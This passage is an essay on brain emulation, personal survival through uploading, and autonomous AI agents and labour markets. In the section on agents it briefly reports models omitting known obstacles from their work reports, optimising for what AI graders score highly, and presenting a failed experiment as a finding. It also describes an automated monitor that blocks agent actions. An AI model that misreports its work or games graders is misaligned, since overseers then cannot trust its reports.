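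Like Ashby's crane, the excavator augments its driver by a factor of a thousand or more, and it replaces the gang of men who would have dug the trench with shovels. But for most of the history of such machines, someone still had to sit in the cab, and people still did the jobs for which an excavator is too big or clumsy, such as carrying boxes upstairs or fitting pipes in a cramped cellar. Exoskeletons make most sense for jobs like these.

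Engineers are building humanoid robots for the same jobs. In November 2025 the company Figure reported that its robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded over 90,000 metal parts. Such robots are no stronger than a fit worker, and most need recharging after a few hours. But engineers can redesign a robot's knees, whereas they have to fit an exoskeleton to a living person without damaging that person's knees. They can also copy one robot's skills to all the others. An employer who can buy a robot has little reason to pay for stronger workers, especially if the strength comes with a risk of heart disease.

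Sarcos, an American company, built an exoskeleton that let its wearer lift 90 kg repeatedly without tiring. In 2023 it stopped trying to sell its machines and turned to software that helps other companies' robots work by themselves. One company's change of plan is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the economics.

The case for stronger bodies therefore rests increasingly on what people want for themselves. A robot can't satisfy an 80-year-old's wish to walk in the hills or a swimmer's wish to race. Longer life is the extreme case. AI can take over a person's digging, and perhaps the search for the drug that keeps her alive, but it can't live the extra years for her.

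## Replacing or copying the brain, and whether the person survives

The biological brain limits how long people can live and how fast they can think when joined to a machine. Some technologists therefore want people to replace their brains piece by piece or copy them into software.

### Two ways out of the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described replacing a brain piece by piece. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves as that layer does. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and the program, and if she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and leaves the program connected. The surgeon repeats this with each deeper layer until the skull is empty and her mind runs on a computer. Philosophers usually discuss a simpler version, in which tiny artificial neurons replace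 the natural ones one at a time and stay inside the head.

No surgeon can yet replace even one neuron with an artificial one. The replacement would have to respond to thousands of inputs as the original did, release the same chemicals, and change its connections as the patient learned. Replacing all 86 billion neurons in five years would also require replacing about 545 every second, day and night.

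The other route is whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain but not necessarily through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just as she does, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

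### From a scan to a running model

Building an emulation takes five steps.

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons while the animal is alive. Nobody has yet done this for every neuron in any species. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain.
2. After the animal's death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
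3. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. Modellers give each neuron an equation and each connection a strength.
5. A computer runs the equations, ideally with a simulated body, so that the model's movements change what it senses.

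The second step destroys the brain, so anyone who wanted an emulation by this method would have to die first.

Many models use a very simple equation for the neuron. In Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, it is

*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

where *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *g* is the input from other neurons and *τ* is 20 milliseconds. The voltage drifts back towards rest unless input pushes it up. If it passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each arriving spike changes *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the connection, upwards if the connection excites and downwards if it inhibits, and *g* then fades over about 5 milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a pulse at the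 same moment.

A real neuron has dozens of kinds of ion channel and a branching shape that affects how its inputs combine. The equation leaves out both and uses the same properties for every neuron in the brain.

### What simulated animals can do

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All of it, about 6,200 synapses | Crawl in a realistic zigzag and combine simple sensory signals |
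| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All of it, including the nerve cord | Walk, groom, feed, find a smell and learn to avoid it |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Run the cortex at rest |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Test whether computers could cope with the size |

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built a model that does everything the worm does. One reason is that some signals travel outside the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Francesco Randi's team measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

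In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the finished map of a male fly's nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Six months earlier, the company Eon Systems had released a video of a virtual fly and said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Virtual dust makes the simulated fly stop and clean its antennae, and taste cues lead it to food. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and it exchanges signals with the body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon reads only a few of them, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each affects movement. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs.

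In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the link between them until the body walked like a fly. A lifelike walk is therefore poor evidence that a fly's wiring produced it. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that his fly was "not a full blown copy" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, published a rebuttal titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

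Minnick and colleagues avoided the problem by not training any part of their model. They built a network of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and put it in a simulated body. Twenty virtual flies then searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources and reached 95 per cent of them. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number for each neuron the same, the flies reached only 18 per cent.

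The wiring made the difference, but it contributed less than the score suggests. A hand-written rule compares the smell on the fly's left and right and sets the direction of the turn. The network supplies only a value for how attractive the smell is. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain used in learning, the fly found none of the three smell sources in a test arena. It found all three when they replaced the missing region's output with a fixed number.

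The virtual fly could also learn. The researchers paired an odour with a punishment signal that weakened certain synapses, and afterwards none of the 20 virtual flies went to it. At first, the flies came to avoid the odour even if it had been absent during the punishment, so they hadn't really learned about it. In a living fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the cells that encode smells respond to any one smell, but in the model 68 per cent did, and most kept firing when there was no smell. The model learned properly only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value, a change that the wiring diagram did not specify.

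The largest detailed model of a mammal's brain comes from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications (2025). It represents a mouse's cortex with about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and divides each neuron into many compartments instead of treating it as a point. The team simulated the cortex at rest. The model doesn't copy any particular mouse, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex and most of the model's connections must be statistical guesses.

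### The distance to a human brain

A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as Minnick's fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill at least a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), and that running a model of it would take one to three million gigabytes of memory.

The cost of mapping a brain is falling. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that human checking would add $7–21 billion. AI has since cut the cost of checking to about the cost of taking the images. But a human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so at the same price per unit of volume, the images alone would cost about $600–900 billion.

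Missing information is a harder problem than money, and it matters more for people than for flies. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) points out that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas in the mammalian cortex a lot depends on learning. A copy of a generic fly brain would satisfy most biologists, but a copy of a generic human brain would be no use to someone who hoped to go on living. Her memories are probably stored largely in the strengths of her synapses, and counting synapses doesn't measure their strengths.

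Researchers quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT expect a complete map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. The Allen Institute says emulating a human brain is "a few decades away". That estimate may be too early, since researchers have had a map of the worm's nervous system for forty years and still have not emulated it.

### Three views of survival

Even if engineers solved all this and could make a perfect emulation, the customer would want to know whether she would be the one who woke up. Turner and Schneider (2020) point out in *Could You Merge With AI?* that asking the emulation wouldn't help. It would have her memories and character, so it would believe it was her whether or not that was true.

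On the pattern view, which Kurzweil holds, a person is the organisation of her mind, and she survives if that organisation does. He compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists although the water is always new. He overstates how much of us is replaced, because the DNA in most of our neurons lasts for life, but much of the brain's material is replaced, and nobody thinks the person has died as a result.

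On the biological view, a person is a particular living thing, or at least its brain. The person survives as food and oxygen replace the brain's atoms because the same organ stays alive throughout. A program on a computer is a different object, however well it imitates the brain.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, intention and character, whatever its cause, rather than identity. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two bodies, and supposed that each half could sustain his memories and character. If only one transplant succeeded, he would survive. If both did, he could not be both people, because they are two different people, yet it would be odd to say that he had died. Parfit concluded that the continuity we have reason to care about can hold even where identity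 does not.

### Two test cases

The first case comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which the philosopher Susan Schneider discusses in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019). Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. He pays a company to scan his brain and copy it into an android. He expects to wake up as the android, but finds himself still lying in the scanner, still ill, while the android leaves to live his life.

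The second case is from the Australian philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a patient's brain with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. She goes to work throughout and never notices a change.

| | Jake's scan | One per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
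| Pattern view | The man and the android are both Jake, which seems impossible | She survives, because her mind keeps its organisation |
| Biological view | The man is Jake and the android is someone new | She dies at some point, though nobody could say in which month |
| Parfit's view | The android isn't Jake, but Jake has most of what makes survival worth wanting | What matters survives, whatever we call the result |

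Schneider uses Jake's case to argue that a merger with AI could end the person who sought it. The pattern view counts both the man and the android as Jake, but they are two people, just as identical twins are, so having the right pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. She considers also requiring that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner meets this condition. But if the condition is necessary, a scan can never save anyone, so customers would be paying for their own replacements.

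Defenders of the pattern view have two other ways to repair it. They can say that a person survives as a copy only if just one version of them exists, but then Jake's survival depends on whether a technician destroys the original. Or they can accept branching, as Michael Cerullo does in *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), where he argues that one person can continue as two. This requires denying that identity works for people as it does for tables and numbers. Parfit would say that which one is really Jake matters less than it seems. On that view, Jake can take comfort on his deathbed that someone will carry on his plans and love his family as he did. Many people share Jake's reaction that he is still going to die.

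Schneider concludes that the continuity condition rules out uploading of any kind. It does rule out scanning, but a brain that surgeons gradually replace inside the skull follows a continuous path through space and time, so she needs another argument to reject that case.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers has two arguments for the gradual route, one about consciousness and one about identity.

In the argument about consciousness, the new parts do exactly what the old ones did, so the patient goes on saying the same things. If she had no experience left by the end, it must have vanished either all at once or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none, which would be strange. If her experience faded instead, at some stage she would sincerely describe a brilliant red sunset while seeing almost nothing, though her reasoning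 was in perfect order. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes her consciousness must have stayed the same.

A sceptic can reply that something strange may still be possible. She might also doubt that any artificial part could do exactly what a neuron does, and past work on worms gives that doubt some support.

Schneider instead proposes a "chip test", in which doctors would use a chip to replace a damaged part of the brain involved in consciousness, then ask the patient whether anything was missing. The test would identify chips that work badly. But it can't settle the case that Chalmers describes, because a chip that copied every function of the tissue would also produce the same reports. The patient would say that nothing was missing whether or not that was true.

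His second argument is about identity. The patient after one month is surely the same person as before, and the same is true of each later month. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. So the patient after 100 months is the same person who started.

Parfit had already imagined surgeons replacing his cells, a few at a time, with copies of Greta Garbo's, so that his memories and character gave way to hers. No single step seems fatal, yet the woman at the end is plainly not Parfit. So replacing someone in small steps isn't enough to show that the person survives. Chalmers's case is more persuasive because the patient's mind stays the same throughout, but that supports her survival only if the mind's organisation is what makes her who she is, which the biological view denies.

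The case is also a problem for people who accept gradual replacement but fear being scanned and copied. If replacing the brain over 100 months is safe, replacing it over 100 hours should be too, and then over 100 seconds. But a replacement that fast is hard to distinguish from destroying the brain and starting up a copy. Chalmers acknowledges this difficulty and doesn't claim to have solved it. He regards gradual uploading as the safest kind.

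### Whether to take the risk

Turner and Schneider ask when someone could survive a merger with AI, given that philosophers disagree about what survival is. They imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is her psychology, she could survive Merge, provided the new parts were conscious and preserved her memories and personality. Some technology might even strengthen her identity, as a diary does for a patient who is losing her memory. If a person is her brain, Merge would kill her at some unnoticed point.

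They also object directly to the idea that the mind is software. A program is abstract, like an equation, whereas people exist in time and make things happen. This objection works against anyone who thinks she is literally a list of instructions, but it is weaker against the claim that she is the program while it runs, because a running program has a location, uses electricity and can steer a car.

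They advise adding AI to a healthy brain without removing any of it, and using biological treatments to keep the brain alive. They also want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies must disclose side effects. The advice is sensible because it's safe on more of the theories, though not all. On the psychological view, a large enough change to someone's memories and character could mean she doesn't survive, even if her brain remains whole.

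The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar reaches a similar conclusion in *Humanity's End* (2010) with an argument modelled on Pascal's wager. He expects medicine to offer long and healthy biological lives by the time uploading works. Someone who uploads would therefore gain only a little over someone who refuses, and would lose everything if the upload is not the same person.

We can put this as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the upload would be her, *U* the value to her of life as an upload and *B* the value of the best biological life she could have instead. If she counts death as zero and simply maximises the expected value, she should upload only when

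*p* > *B*/*U*.

If an uploaded life would be twice as good as the biological one, a person needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that she would survive the upload. If it would be a thousand times as good, as Kurzweil's followers might say, a chance of 0.1 per cent is enough. The same chance is enough for someone like Jake, whose biological life may be nearly over. Agar's wager against uploading is therefore sound advice for healthy people who expect modest benefits, but not for the dying. Parfit would object to basing the decision on *p*, the probability of survival, because he thinks we can have what matters without being the same person.

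### Whether humanity would survive

The same dispute arises about whether the species survives. Altman recommended merging with AI as a way for people to avoid losing to it, and Émile Torres replied that a complete merger would itself be our extinction. Moravec was content that biological people would disappear. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would inherit our culture while we faded away like aged parents.

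In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without successors. If everyone became digital, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, because a species is a population of living organisms, but it would have successors. Torres and Moravec agree on this. They disagree about whether the disappearance would be a loss if the successors carried on what we value.

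People who think humanity matters for its knowledge, art and care for others will probably side with Moravec, while those who value humans as a particular kind of animal, as people value tigers for more than what tigers do, will side with Torres. These positions resemble the pattern and biological views of a person, but someone can hold the pattern view about herself and still want human beings to exist in a thousand years.

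The defence also depends on whether emulations would have experiences and whether our successors would keep the values they inherited, and nobody yet knows either. If emulations had no experiences, our values would pass to a world in which nothing mattered to anyone, and few of Moravec's supporters would call that a continuation. Human descendants have changed their values a good deal in a few centuries, but they have all been children, fallen ill and expected to die, and much of what people care about comes from those experiences.

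How the change came about would matter too. If some people uploaded and others stayed as they were, the species would survive. But Torres's word would apply if the last biological humans had to convert or starve, even if they all lived on as software. Moravec's comparison with children fails in that case, because children don't require their parents to disappear.

### What survivors could lose

Agar also argues that radical enhancement, which takes people far beyond anything human beings have achieved, can deprive us of what we value even if we survive it. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he points out that we admire marathon runners although a car covers the distance much faster. We can imagine what the runner's achievement involves because we know what it is to run until our legs hurt. He thinks many things have this kind of value only for beings with roughly our abilities. A mind a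 million times as capable could read every novel in an afternoon and find nothing in them, and it might have very little interest in its old friends.

Such a mind would probably be content and glad that it had changed, but Agar doesn't count this in favour of the change. He compares it to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which the aliens who have taken over people's bodies assure the remaining humans that they will be happier afterwards. We don't accept their word, because the change has altered the standard they judge by.

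If Agar's argument ruled out radical enhancement only because people would stop caring about what they care about now, it would rule out adolescence as well. A girl of six may love her toy castle and dread becoming someone who doesn't, but we don't think she should avoid growing up. Agar could answer that a child is surrounded by adults who still love her and can explain what adult life is like, while the first person to be radically enhanced would have nobody to ask. That is a good reason to go slowly, but it would no longer apply once some people had been enhanced and had stayed close to those who hadn't.

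Agar's argument depends on the premise that we should judge a changed life by the values we hold before the change. A transhumanist who thinks a wiser being is a better judge of what is worth having will reject it. Parfit's theory gives Agar some support, since what matters in survival, on his view, includes direct links of memory, intention and concern, which can fade even when each year follows smoothly from the last. If the final mind shares almost nothing with the woman who bought the first implant, Parfit would say that little of what mattered to her has survived, even without any interruption. Neither argument counts against twenty more healthy years or a slightly better memory, because she would still care about the same people.

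## AI systems that act without people

Implants, gene editing and uploading all change an existing person. AI companies have put far more work into agents, which need a person only to give them a goal. An agent may then work for hours or days before it produces a program, a proof or a business plan.

### How an agent differs from a tool

An AI agent makes most of its choices after its user has stopped giving instructions, whereas a calculator acts only when its user presses a key. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. As he describes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the agent screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning.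 It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and it proposed prices and a marketing plan. Mollick set the income target and time limit but left the choice of business to the agent, a selection of about 4.5 bits by Ashby's measure.

An employer who needs a second engineer has to find one, but can copy an AI agent and have the copy working almost at once. The copies start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, so ten thousand of them working on a problem will tend to try similar things unless someone tells them to differ. The same number of mathematicians would each draw on a different education.

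Agents keep their own records too. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the agent saves notes to files and rereads them later. The user may never open these files, so they could hardly count as part of her mind in the way Otto's notebook could count as part of his.

An agent also has tendencies that its user didn't choose. During training, engineers give a model many practice tasks, score the results, and adjust the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. This can strengthen habits that nobody wanted. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he complains that the larger of the two models is very good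 at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is only one commentator's experience, but it would be expected if AI graders had scored the practice tasks.

### A long task, step by step

The language model in an AI agent only produces text. An ordinary program carries out the actions specified in that text and returns the results to the model.

1. A person describes the goal and gives the agent files, passwords and a budget.
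2. The model writes a plan. It may divide the work and start further agents, each with its own part.
3. The model asks for an action, such as running some code or searching the web. The program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model compares the result with the plan, changes the plan if necessary and asks for the next action. This cycle may repeat thousands of times.
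5. The model judges that the work is finished, runs any tests it can and writes a report.

Long tasks are harder than short ones because mistakes accumulate. If each of *n* steps goes right with probability *q*, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *qⁿ*. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will finish a task of 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. If it fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, it will finish 90 per cent of the time. Small improvements in self-correction can therefore make much longer tasks possible. In its economic report of January 2026, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer.

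People take part in this process mainly at the start and the end. When they give instructions at the start, they leave out much of what they want because another person would take it for granted. ShellBench, a test published in November 2026, gives agents everyday jobs in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that the best agents failed more than a third of their attempts and broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7 per cent of attempts. In 79.5 per cent of attempts at one task, they failed to allow for picking up a child from school. About a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement, which a user who checked only the result would not have noticed.

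AI agents act too often for people to approve every step. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. If a person took ten seconds to check each decision, Anthropic would need nearly 17,000 full-time checkers. Instead, an automatic monitor examines every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 a month. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them.

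### What agents did in 2026

The most famous work by agents so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for some 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first one started, and another model spent 17 hours converting it into a form a computer could check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

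Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* accurately describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's staff chose the problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about flows without friction in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding agent to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the rest. The agents did everything else, and wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), which would take a person more than 3,000 working years to read at a normal speed.

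Earlier human work also mattered. Scientific American traces the idea of using the outside force to break the equations to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used this idea with Anthropic's models to solve the frictionless problem in August. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release.

The agents replaced mathematicians in nearly all the tasks, but people still made a few decisions that affected the outcome, such as concentrating on the most promising problem and sharing the best ideas. An agent could also learn to make these decisions. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November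 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work without people. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI had done them, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the degree of automation. Claude may well have exaggerated its own role, but that bias would also have inflated February's figure, so it can't easily explain the increase.

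In other tests, agents fall well short of professional standards. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models the kinds of work its staff do and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October, the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). One of them ran an experiment that limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, none of six recent models met the standard on any task, although the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 per cent (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

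Someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in each piece of work, so a score of 82 per cent doesn't mean that AI could take over 82 per cent of Epoch's work. But AI failed every task partly because Epoch had already dropped from the test a simple chart-making task that a model could usually do at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It contains 240 projects that people had completed for pay on the freelance site Upwork, including architectural drawings, logos, sound effects and data analysis. The projects took people 29 hours on average. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare the AI's result with the professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen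 af* (2026) reports that the best model's success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent in November 2026. The index leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months.

| Work | Result in 2026 | How anyone can tell whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | Solved in 88 hours | A program checks every step |
| Prototype operating system | Working after eight days | It starts up and runs on a laptop |
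| Freelance projects | 41.3% as good as a professional's | People compare the two |
| Epoch's own work | No task fully up to standard | Staff grade it by hand |
| Research papers on open-ended questions | Rejected | Expert reviewers read them |

The operating system comes from an Anthropic experiment in which one engineer set the task and Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The rejected papers come from *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. Ashby's account of intelligence as selection helps explain this. Agents can discard millions of bad attempts without help if a program can check them, but if only a person can recognise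 a good result, each attempt takes some of that person's time. The freelance results suggest that the gap may be narrowing, however, because people judge those projects too and the success rate rose sixteenfold in about a year.

### The tenth hour

Whether an agent makes a person's work more valuable depends on how much of her job it can do. Suppose a surveyor's report requires ten one-hour tasks and sells for £300, and AI can do each task it can handle almost instantly for £1. The last column shows the most a client could pay for an hour of the surveyor's time without losing money.

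| Tasks AI can do | Reports she finishes in ten hours | Value of her hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | £30 |
| 5 | 2 | £59 |
| 9 | 10 | £291 |
| 10 | As many as clients want, with or without her | £1 |

With nine of her ten tasks automated, AI is a powerful complement to her work. Her output has risen tenfold, the most that Amdahl's law allows when a person still does a tenth of the work, and every client needs the hour that remains. Once AI can do the tenth task too, it becomes a substitute, and nobody will pay her more for that hour than the £1 it costs to have AI do it. Her hour is worth most just before this happens, so rising pay among people who work with AI is weak evidence that their pay will stay high.

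She might not keep the £291. If other surveyors have the same AI and will work for £30 an hour, they can produce each report for £39, and competition will push the price down towards that. Clients then get most of the benefit. All the surveyors keep their jobs only if clients buy ten times as many reports at about an eighth of the old price. If clients buy three times as many, seven in ten surveyors will have to find other work.

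Some economists answer that people would have work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by hiring him, because her time is worth more in court. If computing power is scarce, its owners will likewise use it where it earns most and leave other jobs to people. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) weighs the rise in automated freelance work against this principle. Comparative advantage gives people a reason to expect employment, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage, because pay for any job that AI could do equally well can't stay above the cost of having AI do it.

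The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extend this reasoning to a whole economy in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which goes to people or to machines. Average pay is then

wage = labour's share of income × output per worker.

Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share of income, but it also raises output. If output per worker doubled while labour's share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, average pay wouldn't change. Acemoglu and Restrepo are most critical of what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers and therefore add little to output.

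A third effect, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, has kept wages rising since the Industrial Revolution and raises labour's share again. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks help people only if people are better at them than machines. A loom could not learn the new job of repairing looms, but an AI agent that can learn most computer work may be able to do a new task as soon as someone thinks of it, which is the best reason to doubt that the past is a guide to AI's effect on wages.

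### The Turing Trap

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks people have some choice about which kind of AI they get. *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that engineers have aimed at imitating people ever since Alan Turing proposed his test, although machines that do what people can't would create more value. Brynjolfsson points out that automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Workers whom AI complements can demand a share of the gains because they are still needed. The trap is that if AI replaces them instead, they lose both their income and the bargaining power they would need to change the arrangement.

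Brynjolfsson blames some of the imbalance on taxes, since the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital. Benchmarks may add to it, because developers like to improve their scores, and the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests both score a model by whether it can do a person's job. No equally prominent test measures how much a model improves a person's work.

His distinction is harder to apply to general-purpose agents than to a particular machine, because the same model can complement one worker and substitute for another. An agent that writes routine code may make an experienced engineer more productive and leave her employer with no reason to hire a graduate.

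### Jobs so far

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using payroll records for millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. An update in November 2025 put the figure at about 16 per cent. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employment held up in those where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

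Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the book learning that graduates bring but not the practical knowledge that comes with experience. If so, firms that give AI nine of a surveyor's ten tasks will eventually run out of people who can do the tenth, because surveyors learn to do it by spending years on the other nine.

Critics point to other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and a halt in hiring at technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic. The comparison within firms answers part of this objection because it removes shocks that hit a whole company, and the result also holds when technology firms are excluded. But higher interest rates could still lead a company to cut its junior programmers first. The Budget Lab at Yale (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster than it did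 after earlier technologies such as the internet. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

These findings can all be true, because young people in a few occupations are too small a group to move national averages. The data all predate the end of 2025, when the best agent could complete one freelance project in 40. The findings show what happened when workers had chatbots, but they are weak evidence about the effects of agents that can complete two projects in five.

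How people use AI may give earlier warning. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into those where the user hands over a task and those where the two work on it together. In the first eight months of 2025, the share in which users gave Claude a task and took the result rose from 27 to 39 per cent. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* describes this trend as growing trust in Claude to complete whole tasks. But by November 2025, collaboration was slightly ahead on Anthropic's chat service, at 52 per cent to 45. Businesses that built Claude into their own software mostly used it to automate tasks. In August 2026, Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* reported on a study of about 250,000 conversations. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. The studies classify conversations differently, so the figures don't form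 a single trend, but the August study counts against the idea that people give AI the chores and keep the important decisions for themselves.

### Successor, danger, subject or tool

People who agree on what agents can do still disagree about how to regard them. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, sees them as humanity's successors, as Moravec did. He argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no organization speaks for all of humanity and could stop the research. He said researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, and he suggests that we could think of such machines as our offspring and take pride in them.

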